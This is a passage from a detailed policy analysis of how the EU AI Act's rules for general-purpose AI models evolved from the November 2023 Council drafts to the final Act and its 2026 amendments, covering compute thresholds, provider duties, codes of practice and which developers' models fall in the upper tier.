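The October note had given no figure for the compute threshold. The new threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, was nearly five times The Future Society's estimate for GPT-4. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would take about 290 days to reach it. The presidency did not explain the choice. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* points to a July 2023 research paper that gave 10²⁶ FLOP as an example of a simple threshold for dangerous capabilities. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 also used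 this figure to decide which models developers had to report to the US government.

A model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP could still fall within the tier. If it matched the best models on benchmarks, it counted as having high-impact capabilities, and its provider had to notify the Commission. But the draft named no benchmarks, so the provider would have had to assess its own model without a defined standard.

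The draft was also imprecise about how to count training compute. It defined a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation "or assignment" involving floating-point numbers. Read literally, this would include storing a number, so totals would be higher than the usual estimates, which count only arithmetic. It was unclear whether later fine-tuning added to a model's total. The 6 December version refers to "cumulative" compute, which makes this clearer.

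The presidency had already used the figure of 10,000 business users in October, when it applied it to products alongside a count of end users that it now dropped. A provider had to have "made available" its model to 10,000 businesses, whether or not they used it. A cloud company with that many registered business customers might therefore have put a model in the upper tier by adding it to its catalogue. A model that anyone could download without registering might never have qualified this way, however many companies ran it.

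### When newer models overtake an old one

Annex I defined high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" GPAI models. Like "most powerful" in the early November draft, this definition was relative to other models, but the 28 November text added a fixed compute threshold, and the two criteria would diverge over time.

The draft did not specify whether a model should be compared with the best models at the time of its release or at a later date. Suppose a company used 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model that equalled the best available at release, and several rivals released much better ones within a year. Compared with those newer models, the company's model would no longer meet the definition of high-impact capabilities, but it would still be presumed to have them because of its training compute. The company could contest that presumption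 only when it first notified the Commission. The Commission did have to keep a public list of upper-tier models "up to date", which might have been a reason to remove this one.

A reasonable argument for letting such a model leave the tier is that it adds little danger if a criminal can get more help from a newer one. But this argument does not apply to faults that spread through other companies' products. A hospital tool built on the old model still gives the same bad advice, and there may now be more such tools.

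The business-user test could have kept a widely used older model in the tier, but the definition of systemic risk in Annex I undermined the test. Annex I defined it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models, and a model that qualified through reach alone might have no such capabilities. Its provider could then argue that the model posed no systemic risk by definition, which is what the provider had to show under the rebuttal procedure.

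*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* criticises the same phrase in the December version. It notes that most of the risks OpenAI listed for GPT-4 had already appeared in smaller models, so the law might ignore them. Under a strict reading, the phrase might have excluded bias and disinformation, which are not specific to the most advanced models. The paper also predicts that such circular definitions would encourage providers to contest their classification.

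### Notification, rebuttal and updating

A provider had two weeks to notify the Commission after its model met the capability or reach test. But the definition of a GPAI model excluded development before release, so a provider could argue that the two weeks began only at release. The Commission might then have learned about a model after customers had started using it. The October duties had begun before release.

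With its notification, the provider could present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, exceptionally, the model posed no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. Under the October proposal, it would only have had to argue that its model was not very capable. Showing that a capable model poses no systemic risk is harder, since nobody can test for every possible harm. As in October, the Commission had no deadline to answer, and it was unclear whether the upper-tier duties applied in the meantime.

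When the Commission designated a model itself, it had to consider the criteria in Annex YY:

- the number of parameters, or the quality or size of the dataset;
- the known or estimated cost of training;
- performance benchmarks.

The list in Annex YY is close to the one that Parliament's co-rapporteurs had proposed in early November, with training cost in place of computing resources. The co-rapporteurs had wanted their criteria to define the upper tier, whereas Spain used its list only to guide decisions on individual models. The annex contained no measure of users, although the AI Office could designate a model for its impact as well as its capabilities. Parliament did better on the main point in that dispute, because the text now set the initial thresholds in the Act itself.

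The Commission could update the thresholds and Annex YY through implementing acts, which give the member states a vote. Parliament disagreed. The presidency listed six such disputes for the ambassadors, five of them about the new GPAI rules, and asked where they could accept delegated acts instead. It said it intended to "insist on implementing acts". For the thresholds, this position was legally weak, because changing a number in the Act amends it, and under the EU treaties the Commission can do that only by delegated act. The Council of the EU acknowledged this in a January 2024 note, for both the compute threshold and the designation criteria.

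### What providers would have to do

Every provider of a GPAI model would have had to:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols that reflected the state of the art;
- keep technical documentation of the model, its training and its test results;
- give companies building on the model the information they needed, unless it was already widely available;
- adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, including rights holders' opt-outs;
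- publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template;
- mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way.

In its cover note, the presidency described the provisions as containing "only very limited obligations". That is fair in comparison with Parliament's Article 28b, but the required documentation was substantial. Even a start-up with a modest model would have had to record the parameter count, the training compute and time, the type of hardware, the main design choices and how it had obtained and selected its data.

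Model evaluation looks like a late addition to the list, probably inserted at the top without correcting the references in the annexes. The headings of two annexes call the technical documentation item (a) and the information for customers item (b), but in the article they are items (b) and (c), after evaluation.

Providers in the upper tier had four further duties:

- engage with the Commission to help produce codes of practice;
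- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The first of these is a duty to help write the guidance, so only the other three directly required safer models. Compared with October, the upper tier had lost its compulsory outside scrutiny:

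| | October note | 28 November text |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Regular testing by outsiders, starting before release | No separate duty; providers describe any testing "where applicable" |
| Independent audits | Regular compliance checks | No regular audits; the AI Office may evaluate a model |
| Systemic risks | A system for assessing and reducing them | A duty to assess and mitigate them |
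| Incidents and cybersecurity | Not among the listed duties | New duties |
| Popular GPAI systems | A separate category with its own duties | No separate category |

The governance draft that Akin reported in early November let providers use their own red teams but made the testing compulsory. The 28 November text only required providers to describe in their documentation any red-teaming they had done. The duty to assess systemic risks might still have forced some adversarial testing in practice, since it is difficult to find out how a model can cause harm without trying to make it do so, but a provider could have disputed how much was needed.

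Annex II restored some of the lost scrutiny. It largely followed the early November governance draft, including its remote testing of models and its fines. If an evaluation raised serious concern about a systemic risk, the Office could require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it. These powers were considerable, but most of the tests would have come after release, and only for models the Office chose to examine.

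The presidency also proposed a recital (an explanatory passage in the preamble) that would ease the duties of very large platforms and search engines. If one of them built a model into its service, authorities would presume that its risk management under the Digital Services Act satisfied the corresponding AI Act duties, except for significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act did not cover. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* objects that this seems to assume the platform had developed the model itself. If it had bought the model from another company, its risk checks might reveal little about how that company had trained the model.

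For GPAI systems, Spain returned to the Council's Article 4b. If customers could use a system directly for at least one high-risk purpose, its provider would have to list the permitted high-risk uses and meet an adapted version of the high-risk requirements. A provider that wanted to exclude such uses would have to add technical barriers, such as making the system refuse certain prompts. These product rules were the part of the text closest to what France, Germany and Italy had asked for.

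### Codes of practice as an answer to the three governments

The presidency's main concession to the three governments was to let providers demonstrate compliance through codes of practice. The Commission would encourage companies and national authorities to draw up codes covering both tiers' duties, including which systemic risks to look for and how to manage them. It could then approve a code by implementing act. A provider that followed an approved code would be presumed to comply with the duties the code covered.

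A provider that refused to join would have to show the Commission that it complied by "alternative adequate means", which could include other self-regulatory schemes. A footnote proposed a recital on model cards, which were central to the three governments' paper.

Despite these concessions, the codes had a different legal role from the one the three governments wanted. Euractiv (2023) reported that the governments were asking for codes of conduct without a sanctions system, at least at first. Under Spain's plan, the duties were in the law and a code was one way to meet them, so a company that ignored both the code and the underlying duty could be fined without new legislation.

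The day before it sent this text, the presidency had told Parliament that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, Agence Europe reported. The text relied on codes for the methods of compliance but went beyond them in the duties it imposed. According to DLA Piper, Parliament's negotiators had written on 24 November that they could accept codes that supplemented binding transparency rules, and the text came close to their position on this point. They also wanted small companies, civil society and academics to draft the codes. The presidency gave this role mainly to providers, while civil society "may support the process".

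The arrangement also depended on codes that did not yet exist. If the rules took effect before the Commission had approved one, every provider would have had to prove compliance some other way, even though some duties were vague, such as ensuring an "adequate level" of cybersecurity. The text set no deadline for the codes and offered no substitute if the drafting failed, but the 6 December version added both.

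### The ambassadors' meeting of 1 December

The presidency asked the ambassadors whether they could accept the proposals on models and systems, and whether they had any flexibility on two further points. One was to add energy consumption measurements to the codes for upper-tier models. This was a small part of what Parliament wanted, since its Article 28b required every provider to reduce energy use. The other was to exempt open-source models from the Act if they posed no systemic risk, and open-source systems if they were not high-risk. As the question was worded, an exempt model's developer would not even have had to publish a summary of its training content.

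Coreper began work on the mandate on 29 November and turned to foundation models on 1 December. The Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2023) states only that the committee "finished preparing a revised mandate", and lists document 16097/23 among the papers. Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council's revised negotiating mandate* confirms that member states approved it. The Council's January 2024 note gives 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold in that mandate, so the ambassadors had accepted Spain's figure as a negotiating position.

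The summary record does not include a vote count or the ambassadors' answers on energy and open source. The best indirect evidence is the European Commission's version of 6 December, which includes both ideas in altered form. Every provider would document its model's energy consumption, and upper-tier providers would also report it, which went further than the presidency's question. The open-source exemption was narrower, because the copyright duties and the training summary still applied. This suggests the governments had not ruled out either idea, but the Commission may instead have been responding to Parliament.

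Table.Media reported that, after the meeting, the presidency was confident it could win back the support of France, Germany and Italy for the Council's mandate. The mandate allowed Spain to negotiate on the basis of its text but did not commit any government to vote for the result. On 6 December, as the final trilogue began, Eunews (2023) reported that the three countries' opposition to the tiers was still the main obstacle to a deal.

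## The December trilogue and the law that followed

The final trilogue began on the afternoon of 6 December 2023 and ended shortly before midnight on 8 December. The negotiators discussed foundation models early and had broadly agreed on the rules for them by the morning of 7 December. After that they argued mainly about police use of AI, including facial recognition.

For the rules on models, the negotiators appear to have worked from the European Commission's compromise text of 6 December, the fourth version. Compared with the text the presidency had sent the ambassadors on 28 November, it made the upper tier easier to enter, increased that tier's duties and reduced the baseline duties.

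| | 28 November | 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Compute presumption | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, counted cumulatively |
| Number of business users | A separate route into the upper tier | One of several criteria when the Commission designates a model |
| Changing the thresholds | Implementing acts | Delegated acts |
| Model evaluation | Every GPAI model | Upper tier only |
| Adversarial testing | Described in the documentation "where applicable" | Compulsory in the upper tier |
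| Energy use | A question to the governments | Documented by every provider, and also reported in the upper tier |
| Open-source models | A question to the governments | Exempt from most duties unless in the upper tier |
| Presumption of conformity | For following an approved code of practice | For following a European harmonised standard |

### A lower threshold and a missing route

The ten thousand chips would reach the new threshold in about 29 days, compared with about 290 for the old one. The 6 December text gives no reason for the change. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) report in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* that the Commission later said 10²⁵ FLOP captured GPT-4 and possibly Google's Gemini. The November figure would have left GPT-4 out, so a wish to include it is a plausible but unconfirmed motive.

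The negotiators removed the user-number route in a hurry. The last of November's three routes, a decision by the AI Office, had covered models equivalent to "those of points a) and b)", meaning the capability and user-number routes. When the user-number route was removed, the decision became point (b), but its wording stayed the same. Under a literal reading, the Office would have had to compare a model with the Office's own decision. A provider would also have had to notify the Commission of that decision, because the notification duty still applied to both points.

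The same text still included the figure of 10,000 registered business users, but in Annex YY, which lists the criteria for designating individual models. The figure appears there as item "4" in a lettered list, after an opening bracket that is never closed. The text also added the number of registered end users to the annex, without a threshold, along with training compute, the kinds of input and output a model handles, its autonomy and the tools it can use.

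A smaller change corrected a weakness in the November text. A provider could have argued that its two weeks to notify the Commission began only at release. Under the December version, the two weeks began when the provider met the test or when "it becomes known" that it would. A developer will usually know this well before the model is finished, because it has to plan and pay for a large training run in advance.

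### What moved between the tiers

The November text required all providers to evaluate their models, but the December text required this only of upper-tier providers. Other providers still had to record "the results of its evaluation" in a model's documentation, though they no longer had to carry out an evaluation. They also had less to document, since only upper-tier providers had to describe their evaluation methods, their adversarial testing and how the system's software components fit together.

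Upper-tier providers now had to "conduct and document" adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. This restored part of October's red-teaming duty but not the requirement to use outside testers, since the annex expressly allowed internal testing.

In December the presumption of conformity moved from approved codes to harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A code became a way to demonstrate compliance until such a standard existed, so France, Germany and Italy kept their codes, but with less legal protection.

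The open-source exemption also seems to have been drafted in haste. One version, in the article on scope, left open-source developers with only the duties on the training summary and, in brackets, the copyright policy. An older version, in the article on duties, kept only the duty in "paragraph 1(e)", which no longer existed because the drafters had removed evaluation from the list and the letters had shifted. They marked the older version for deletion.

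### What the institutions announced

The three institutions described the agreement slightly differently. The Council's announcement of 9 December used the older terms, listing transparency duties for foundation models and a stricter regime for "high-impact" ones, whose performance was "well above the average". That last phrase is not in the legal drafts, and as a test it would have covered far more models than a comparison with the most advanced ones.

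Parliament's announcement was closer to the text. It listed technical documentation, copyright compliance and summaries of training content for all GPAI models. For those with systemic risk, it added evaluation, adversarial testing, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity and reports on energy efficiency. It credited Parliament's negotiators with securing these stricter duties. The Commission stressed that codes of practice, developed with industry, scientists and civil society, would put the duties into effect.

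None of this wording was final. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, written in January 2024, relied on a presidency text of 7 December that Contexte had leaked, because the institutions had not published a text. The leaked text already included the 10²⁵ FLOP presumption, the delegated acts and the 10,000-user criterion. Officials spent the following weeks on the recitals and technical details, and the ambassadors approved the result unanimously on 2 February 2024, with France, Germany and Italy in favour. Parliament voted for it on 13 March and the Council adopted it on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

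### Definitions and classification in the final Act

Article 3 keeps the November definitions of "high-impact capabilities" and of a floating-point operation, including the latter's unusual reference to an "assignment". The definition of a GPAI model now also requires "significant generality". Under a recital, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, should be considered to meet this requirement.

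Under the 6 December text, a systemic risk had to have a significant impact on the market because of the model's reach *and* its actual or foreseeable negative effects on matters such as health, security or fundamental rights. The final Act changed *and* to *or*. This matters if, for example, a company gives a powerful model to a few dozen laboratories and it turns out to help people make a dangerous pathogen. Under the December wording, the company could have argued that a model with so few users had no reach and therefore posed no systemic risk. Under the Act, the foreseeable harm can be enough if it can spread at scale across the value chain.

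A systemic risk must still be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models, a phrase that *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* had criticised. A recital softens this requirement by listing harmful bias, discrimination and disinformation as examples of systemic risks, all of which smaller models can also cause.

Under Article 51, a model enters the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, or if the Commission decides, considering the criteria in Annex XIII, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The drafters corrected the stray cross-reference but kept the word "impact". Because the only remaining point of comparison concerns capabilities, the Act does not specify how much impact would be equivalent.

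Annex XIII is the final form of Annex YY and contains the 10,000-user presumption. Its move from the article to an annex makes a practical difference. Take a company that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and supplies it to 12,000 businesses in the EU:

1. Under the November text, the law would have presumed that the model belonged in the upper tier, and the company would have had two weeks to notify the Commission.
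2. Under the Act, the number of customers creates no duty to notify. The law presumes only that the model has a high impact on the market.
3. The Commission has to learn of the model, weigh that impact along with the other criteria and decide whether to designate it.

This means that companies are not automatically penalised for gaining customers, and that a widely used but unremarkable model will probably stay out of the upper tier unless the Commission examines it on its own initiative.

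Article 52 keeps the notification and rebuttal procedure and adds a right to request reassessment. A provider can make the request six months after the Commission has designated its model, if it has new, objective reasons. This would help a company once newer models have overtaken its own. The provision covers only models that the Commission designated itself, not those classified through the compute presumption.

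### Duties in the final Act

Article 53 keeps the baseline duties on documentation, information for companies building on the model, copyright, and summaries of training content. Open-source models outside the upper tier are exempt from the first two. Article 54, which had no counterpart in the December text, requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

Article 55 made adversarial testing part of model evaluation and kept the November duties on systemic risks, serious incidents and cybersecurity. It omitted the separate duty to report energy use that Parliament had announced in December. Providers only have to include known or estimated energy consumption in the technical documentation. Smith and colleagues note that the AI Office can ask for this figure but that companies building on the model have no right to it.

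*Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, an August 2024 analysis by Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, counts 25 requirements in the Act. Most require providers to give information to authorities or to companies building on their models. Only one, the training summary, requires a provider to disclose anything to the public. The paper finds that, outside the upper tier, only the copyright policy requires providers to do something other than disclose information. It criticises the lack of access for independent auditors and of a channel for users to report harm. The October note had proposed independent audits and provision for citizens' complaints.

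### What small companies gained

Several of the concessions apply to any company with a modest model, whatever the company's size. The documentation need only be "appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". Providers outside the upper tier can join a code of practice for the baseline duties alone. The open-source exemption helps a three-person team that gives its model away, but Meta could also use it for a model below the threshold.

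Article 56, on codes of practice, contains the clause that most directly concerns company size. Participants may have to report regularly on how they are carrying out their commitments, and these reporting commitments must reflect "differences in size and capacity". The clause was already in the 28 November text and changed little afterwards. It affects how much a small company reports about its safety work, but a start-up with an upper-tier model must still evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The safety chapter of the code published in July 2025 likewise allows smaller companies to be exempted from some of the reporting.

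A recital goes further and calls for simplified ways for small and medium-sized companies to comply without "excessive cost". When a company fine-tunes another's model, the recital also limits its duties to the changes it has made, which addresses much of Stability AI's complaint about Parliament's text. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but do not themselves create exemptions.

The rules on fines contain no such concession. A GPAI provider can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bommasani and colleagues point out that Parliament had proposed 2% or €10 million. The €15 million maximum applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million faces a maximum fine larger than its annual sales, whereas 3% would be €300,000. For most other breaches of the Act, small companies face the lower of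 the two amounts. The drafters who worried about small developers left this difference in place. The Commission must set fines proportionately, so it is unlikely to impose the maximum on such a start-up.

### From guidelines to enforcement

The rules on GPAI models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on which models the rules cover. Under their indicative criterion, a model is a GPAI model if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission had suggested 10²² in a consultation that April, so the final threshold leaves out some smaller developers. The upper tier begins at 10²⁵ FLOP. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which would put it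 in the baseline tier. It would need roughly 33 trillion tokens to reach the upper tier.

The compute figure is only an indication, because the legal definition still depends on generality. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP solely to transcribe speech, which exceeds the figure but is not a GPAI model. These rules therefore do not cover the ordinary speech recogniser that the Council's Article 4b would have covered. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 50-billion-parameter model, that would be 2 × 10²³ FLOP, far more than most fine-tuning requires.

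The code of practice appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. In October 2026 the Commission had still not requested harmonised standards for GPAI models, according to Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a briefing by Parliament's research service. Only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity, so no GPAI provider can yet rely on that presumption. Providers can follow the code, but it gives them less legal certainty than the November 2023 text would have done.

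For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their availability and impose fines (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine*, 2026). The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). That is a small team to examine the models of the world's largest AI companies, though it can call on outside experts.

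The first publicly known uses of the rules have been requests for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

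### The amendments of 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It also extended some of the Act's measures for small and medium-sized companies to "small mid-caps", somewhat larger firms with fewer than 750 employees. This extension was meant to keep companies from facing the full rules as soon as they outgrow the smaller category. That problem is a milder version of the "glass ceiling" that CCIA Europe had complained of in 2023.

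The Digital Omnibus left the tiers largely unchanged. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definitions of a GPAI model, high-impact capabilities and systemic risk with their 2024 wording. The Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus kept the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, which was not among the five political questions that a Council of the EU note listed as open in April 2026. In its announcement of 16 June 2026, Parliament described the amendments as maintaining the Act's main provisions. The threshold therefore appears to be unchanged in December 2026, although the Commission can still alter it by delegated act.

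One of the five questions concerned GPAI models. The 2023 scheme had the Commission supervise models and national authorities supervise the products built on them. The Commission proposed putting the AI Office in charge of both when the same company had developed the model and the product. By April 2026 Parliament and the Council agreed on this role, but they still disagreed about whether national authorities could step in if the Office took no action.

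Some critics are more concerned with how the EU checks what providers tell it. In an open letter to the EU's heads of government, summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and two other organisations, with support from researchers including Stuart Russell, argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify figures such as training compute. This matters for the upper tier because a provider close to 10²⁵ FLOP calculates for itself whether it has crossed the threshold.

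## The same models under each definition

In November 2023 Bommasani complained that the debate over tiers was often "handwavy" and asked governments to test each proposal on existing models. None of the Spanish texts listed the models it would cover. Researchers have since estimated the training compute of most leading models, so we can now run that test and check which companies ended up above the threshold that became law.

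### Four ways to sort models

Bommasani described four possible bases for tiers: the developer, the resources used to build the model, its evaluation results, and its demonstrated impact on society. He rejected sorting by developer, and none of the Spanish texts used it.

Among the criteria based on resources, Bommasani saw the appeal of training compute, which developers can measure and estimate in advance. But it doesn't reflect how a developer distributes a model, and techniques that use little compute can change a model a great deal. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give answers more like the ones they prefer. Bommasani would have accepted compute only in combination with other criteria.

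Models can also be evaluated before release, but Bommasani, who had helped design the HELM benchmarks, thought in 2023 that evaluations were not yet suitable for this purpose.

He preferred demonstrated impact, which Stanford CRFM also chose as the basis for its December proposal. Impact would be known too late to trigger duties before release, and it was hard to use because nobody was tracking it. To track it, he proposed requiring providers of high-risk systems to name their foundation model when they registered, an idea the October note had also floated. Regulators could then count the systems built on each model, or the high-risk areas those systems covered, such as hiring and credit. These counts would show a model's impact much as citations show a scientific paper's influence, and they would work for both open and closed models.

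The criteria in each text fall under these headings:

| Text | Resources | Evaluations | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| October note | Training compute, with no figure; possibly the amount of data | A long-term aim, once the tools existed | Possibly the number of high-risk applications; user numbers for products only |
| Early November draft | Left to the Commission | Left to the Commission | Left to the Commission |
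| Parliament's reply | Data, parameters and compute | Benchmarks | None |
| 28 November text | 10²⁶ FLOP; also parameters, data and cost when designating a model | Benchmarks | 10,000 business users |
| 6 December text and the Act | 10²⁵ FLOP; also parameters, data and cost when designating a model | Benchmarks; also autonomy and access to tools when designating a model | Business users and end users, only when designating a model |

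The 28 November text came closest to the mixed approach that Bommasani thought might be more robust. It was also the only text to set a number of users that could by itself have put a *model* in the upper tier.

### Four models of late 2023

The four test cases are GPT-4, Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Stable Diffusion. Llama 2 70B is the largest version of the open model Meta released in July 2023. Mistral 7B is a small open model Mistral released that September, and Stable Diffusion is an image generator.

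OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, puts it at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the likely hardware and length of training, and labels the estimate low-precision. For Llama 2 70B, Meta disclosed both the parameters and the data (2 trillion tokens), so the usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

Mistral did not disclose how much data it used, but the same rule can run backwards. To reach 10²⁵ FLOP, a model with 7 billion parameters would need

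10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 7 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁴ tokens,

or 240 trillion, about 120 times as many as Llama 2. Mistral 7B is therefore far below that line. The rule does not suit image models, but Epoch AI notes a reported figure of less than 10²³ FLOP for Stable Diffusion 3, which came out in 2024. The versions people were using in 2023 probably needed no more.

| | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B | Mistral 7B | Stable Diffusion |
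|---|---|---|---|---|
| October note: presumption from compute | No figure; probably not | No figure; almost certainly not | No figure; almost certainly not | No figure; almost certainly not |
| Early November draft | No criteria | No criteria | No criteria | No criteria |
| 28 November: presumption from compute | No | No | No | No |
| 28 November: presumption from business users | Very probably | Possibly | Unlikely | Unlikely |
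| 6 December and the Act: presumption from compute | Yes | No | No | No |
| 28 November and later: designation | Likely at first; unnecessary under the Act | Possible, for wide use | Possible, for wide use | Doubtful, as it may not be a GPAI model |

The French, German and Italian paper would have treated all four alike, with a model card for each and no upper tier.

**GPT-4.** The October threshold was tied to the best models expected in 2024 and 2025, and later estimates of training compute give some idea of where it would have fallen if the forecast had been accurate. Epoch AI's estimates for leading models of 2024 include 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.8 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and xAI's Grok-3 reached 4.6 × 10²⁶ in 2025. GPT-4 is below all of these, so Dragoș Tudorache's assurance that any definition would include models such as ChatGPT's would probably have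 depended on an exception from the AI Office or on the separate category for popular products.

Under the 28 November text, GPT-4 had about a fifth of the compute needed for the presumption, but it could have entered the upper tier in two other ways. The first was by matching the most advanced models of its day. GPT-4 was one of them, though OpenAI could have disputed this because the text named no benchmark. The second was by its number of business users, which would have been harder to dispute. OpenAI announced in November 2023 that two million developers were using its API. Not all of them used GPT-4, but the model would have met the test if one in 200 had been a business in the EU with access to it.

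Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute is 2.1 times the December threshold, so the presumption applies unless the estimate is more than double the true figure. GPT-4's number of customers therefore no longer mattered for its classification.

**The open language models.** Llama 2 70B fell short of even the December threshold by a factor of 12. The business-user test would have separated it from Mistral 7B because of how the two models were released. Meta asked people to request access before downloading Llama 2, so it had something like a register of users, whereas anyone could download Mistral 7B without signing up. Meta would therefore have been more likely to face heavier duties, even though its release was more cautious.

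Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposed measuring a model's reach by counting its users. Each company that hosts a model, even one built by another company, would report how many people used it that month through an app or an API, and the regulator would add up the totals. Downloads would not count, because they do not show how many people use a model or whether those people are in the EU. The researchers were mainly concerned with bias, which can shift public opinion when millions of people rely on the same model, even a mediocre one. They considered this harm less severe than the dangers of the most advanced models but almost certainly happening already. They acknowledged that counting users would bring weaker models and more companies into the upper tier.

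**Stable Diffusion**, an image model that people had widely misused, was below every compute threshold in the drafts. If its training took less than 10²³ FLOP, that was under 1% of the December threshold. It may also fall outside the baseline tier, since the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use 10²³ FLOP as a rough test for a GPAI model. The lowest figure that negotiators discussed, 10²¹ FLOP, would probably have covered it, along with Llama 2, Mistral 7B and many other language models.

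The 6 December text partly addressed this. When designating a model, the Commission was to consider the state of the art for each type of input and output, so it could compare an image generator with other image generators. This matters because compute alone still does not single out image models. In mid-2025 Epoch AI found no image model that it believed exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, although it thought three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, probably did. Counting users would not have helped much with Stable Diffusion either, because people can run it on their own computers, and Röttger and colleagues did not count such private use.

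### Who crossed the threshold

Supporters of tiers had predicted that the upper tier would cover few developers, nearly all of them rich. The Future Society expected about ten, and the open letter backing Spain's approach expected fewer than 20. They were about right. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, from 12 developers:

| Home country | Developers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI (8), Google (6), Anthropic (5), Inflection (2), Meta (2), xAI (2), Nvidia (1) | 26 |
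| China | Zhipu (2), ByteDance (1), Huawei (1) | 4 |
| France | Mistral (2) | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco (1) | 1 |

Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models, and it inferred many of its figures from benchmark scores, a method that was off by an average factor of 2.2 in its own tests. The overall pattern is still clear, and one would expect it because compute costs money. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) count this as an advantage of compute thresholds, because the thresholds direct regulation at the developers with the most resources.

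Mistral, the most successful European developer, is the only European company on the list, which is awkward because France had defended Mistral's interests energetically in 2023. Aleph Alpha is not on the list. Mistral released Mistral Large in February 2024, the same month the ambassadors approved the Act. Epoch AI estimates the model's compute at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, from the reported cost of training and the price of renting chips. That is only 10% above the threshold, well within the margin of error, but the estimate for Mistral Large 2, released that July, is 2.1 × 10²⁵, the same as for GPT-4. Spain's November figure of 10²⁶ would have excluded both models unless they had qualified through capabilities or business users.

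The heavier duties did not stop Mistral from training larger models. In October 2026 Mistral introduced Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. The company trained it on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres and gave no figure for compute. Two rough calculations narrow it down:

- By the rule of thumb, which counts only the parameters in use, the model would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after about 34 trillion tokens. That is a plausible amount of data for a leading model. Reaching 10²⁶ would take 340 trillion, which is not.
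- If each chip managed 10¹⁵ operations per second, the whole cluster would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 30 days and 10²⁶ in about ten months.

Mistral Large 4 is therefore quite possibly above the Act's threshold and very probably below Spain's.

Mistral Large 4 also has abilities of the kind the upper tier was meant for. The European Commission's December compromise named offensive hacking capabilities among the systemic risks. The model ranks among the world's top five on an independent index of how well models find and fix security flaws, and it solves 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a test drawn from security competitions. Mistral argues that defenders need such a model because several leading closed models refuse this work. That may well be true, but attackers can use the same skills. Mistral had security companies and state authorities test the model before making it available for download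 on 29 October, according to Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026). No regulator can recall copies already downloaded. This is a good argument for basing tiers on the model and against treating challengers more lightly just because they are challengers.

"Start-up" has also become a less useful label. Anthropic, one of the start-ups in Bommasani's argument against sorting by developer, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). A law exempting it as a small company in 2023 would soon have needed rewriting.

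### A fixed threshold and growing training runs

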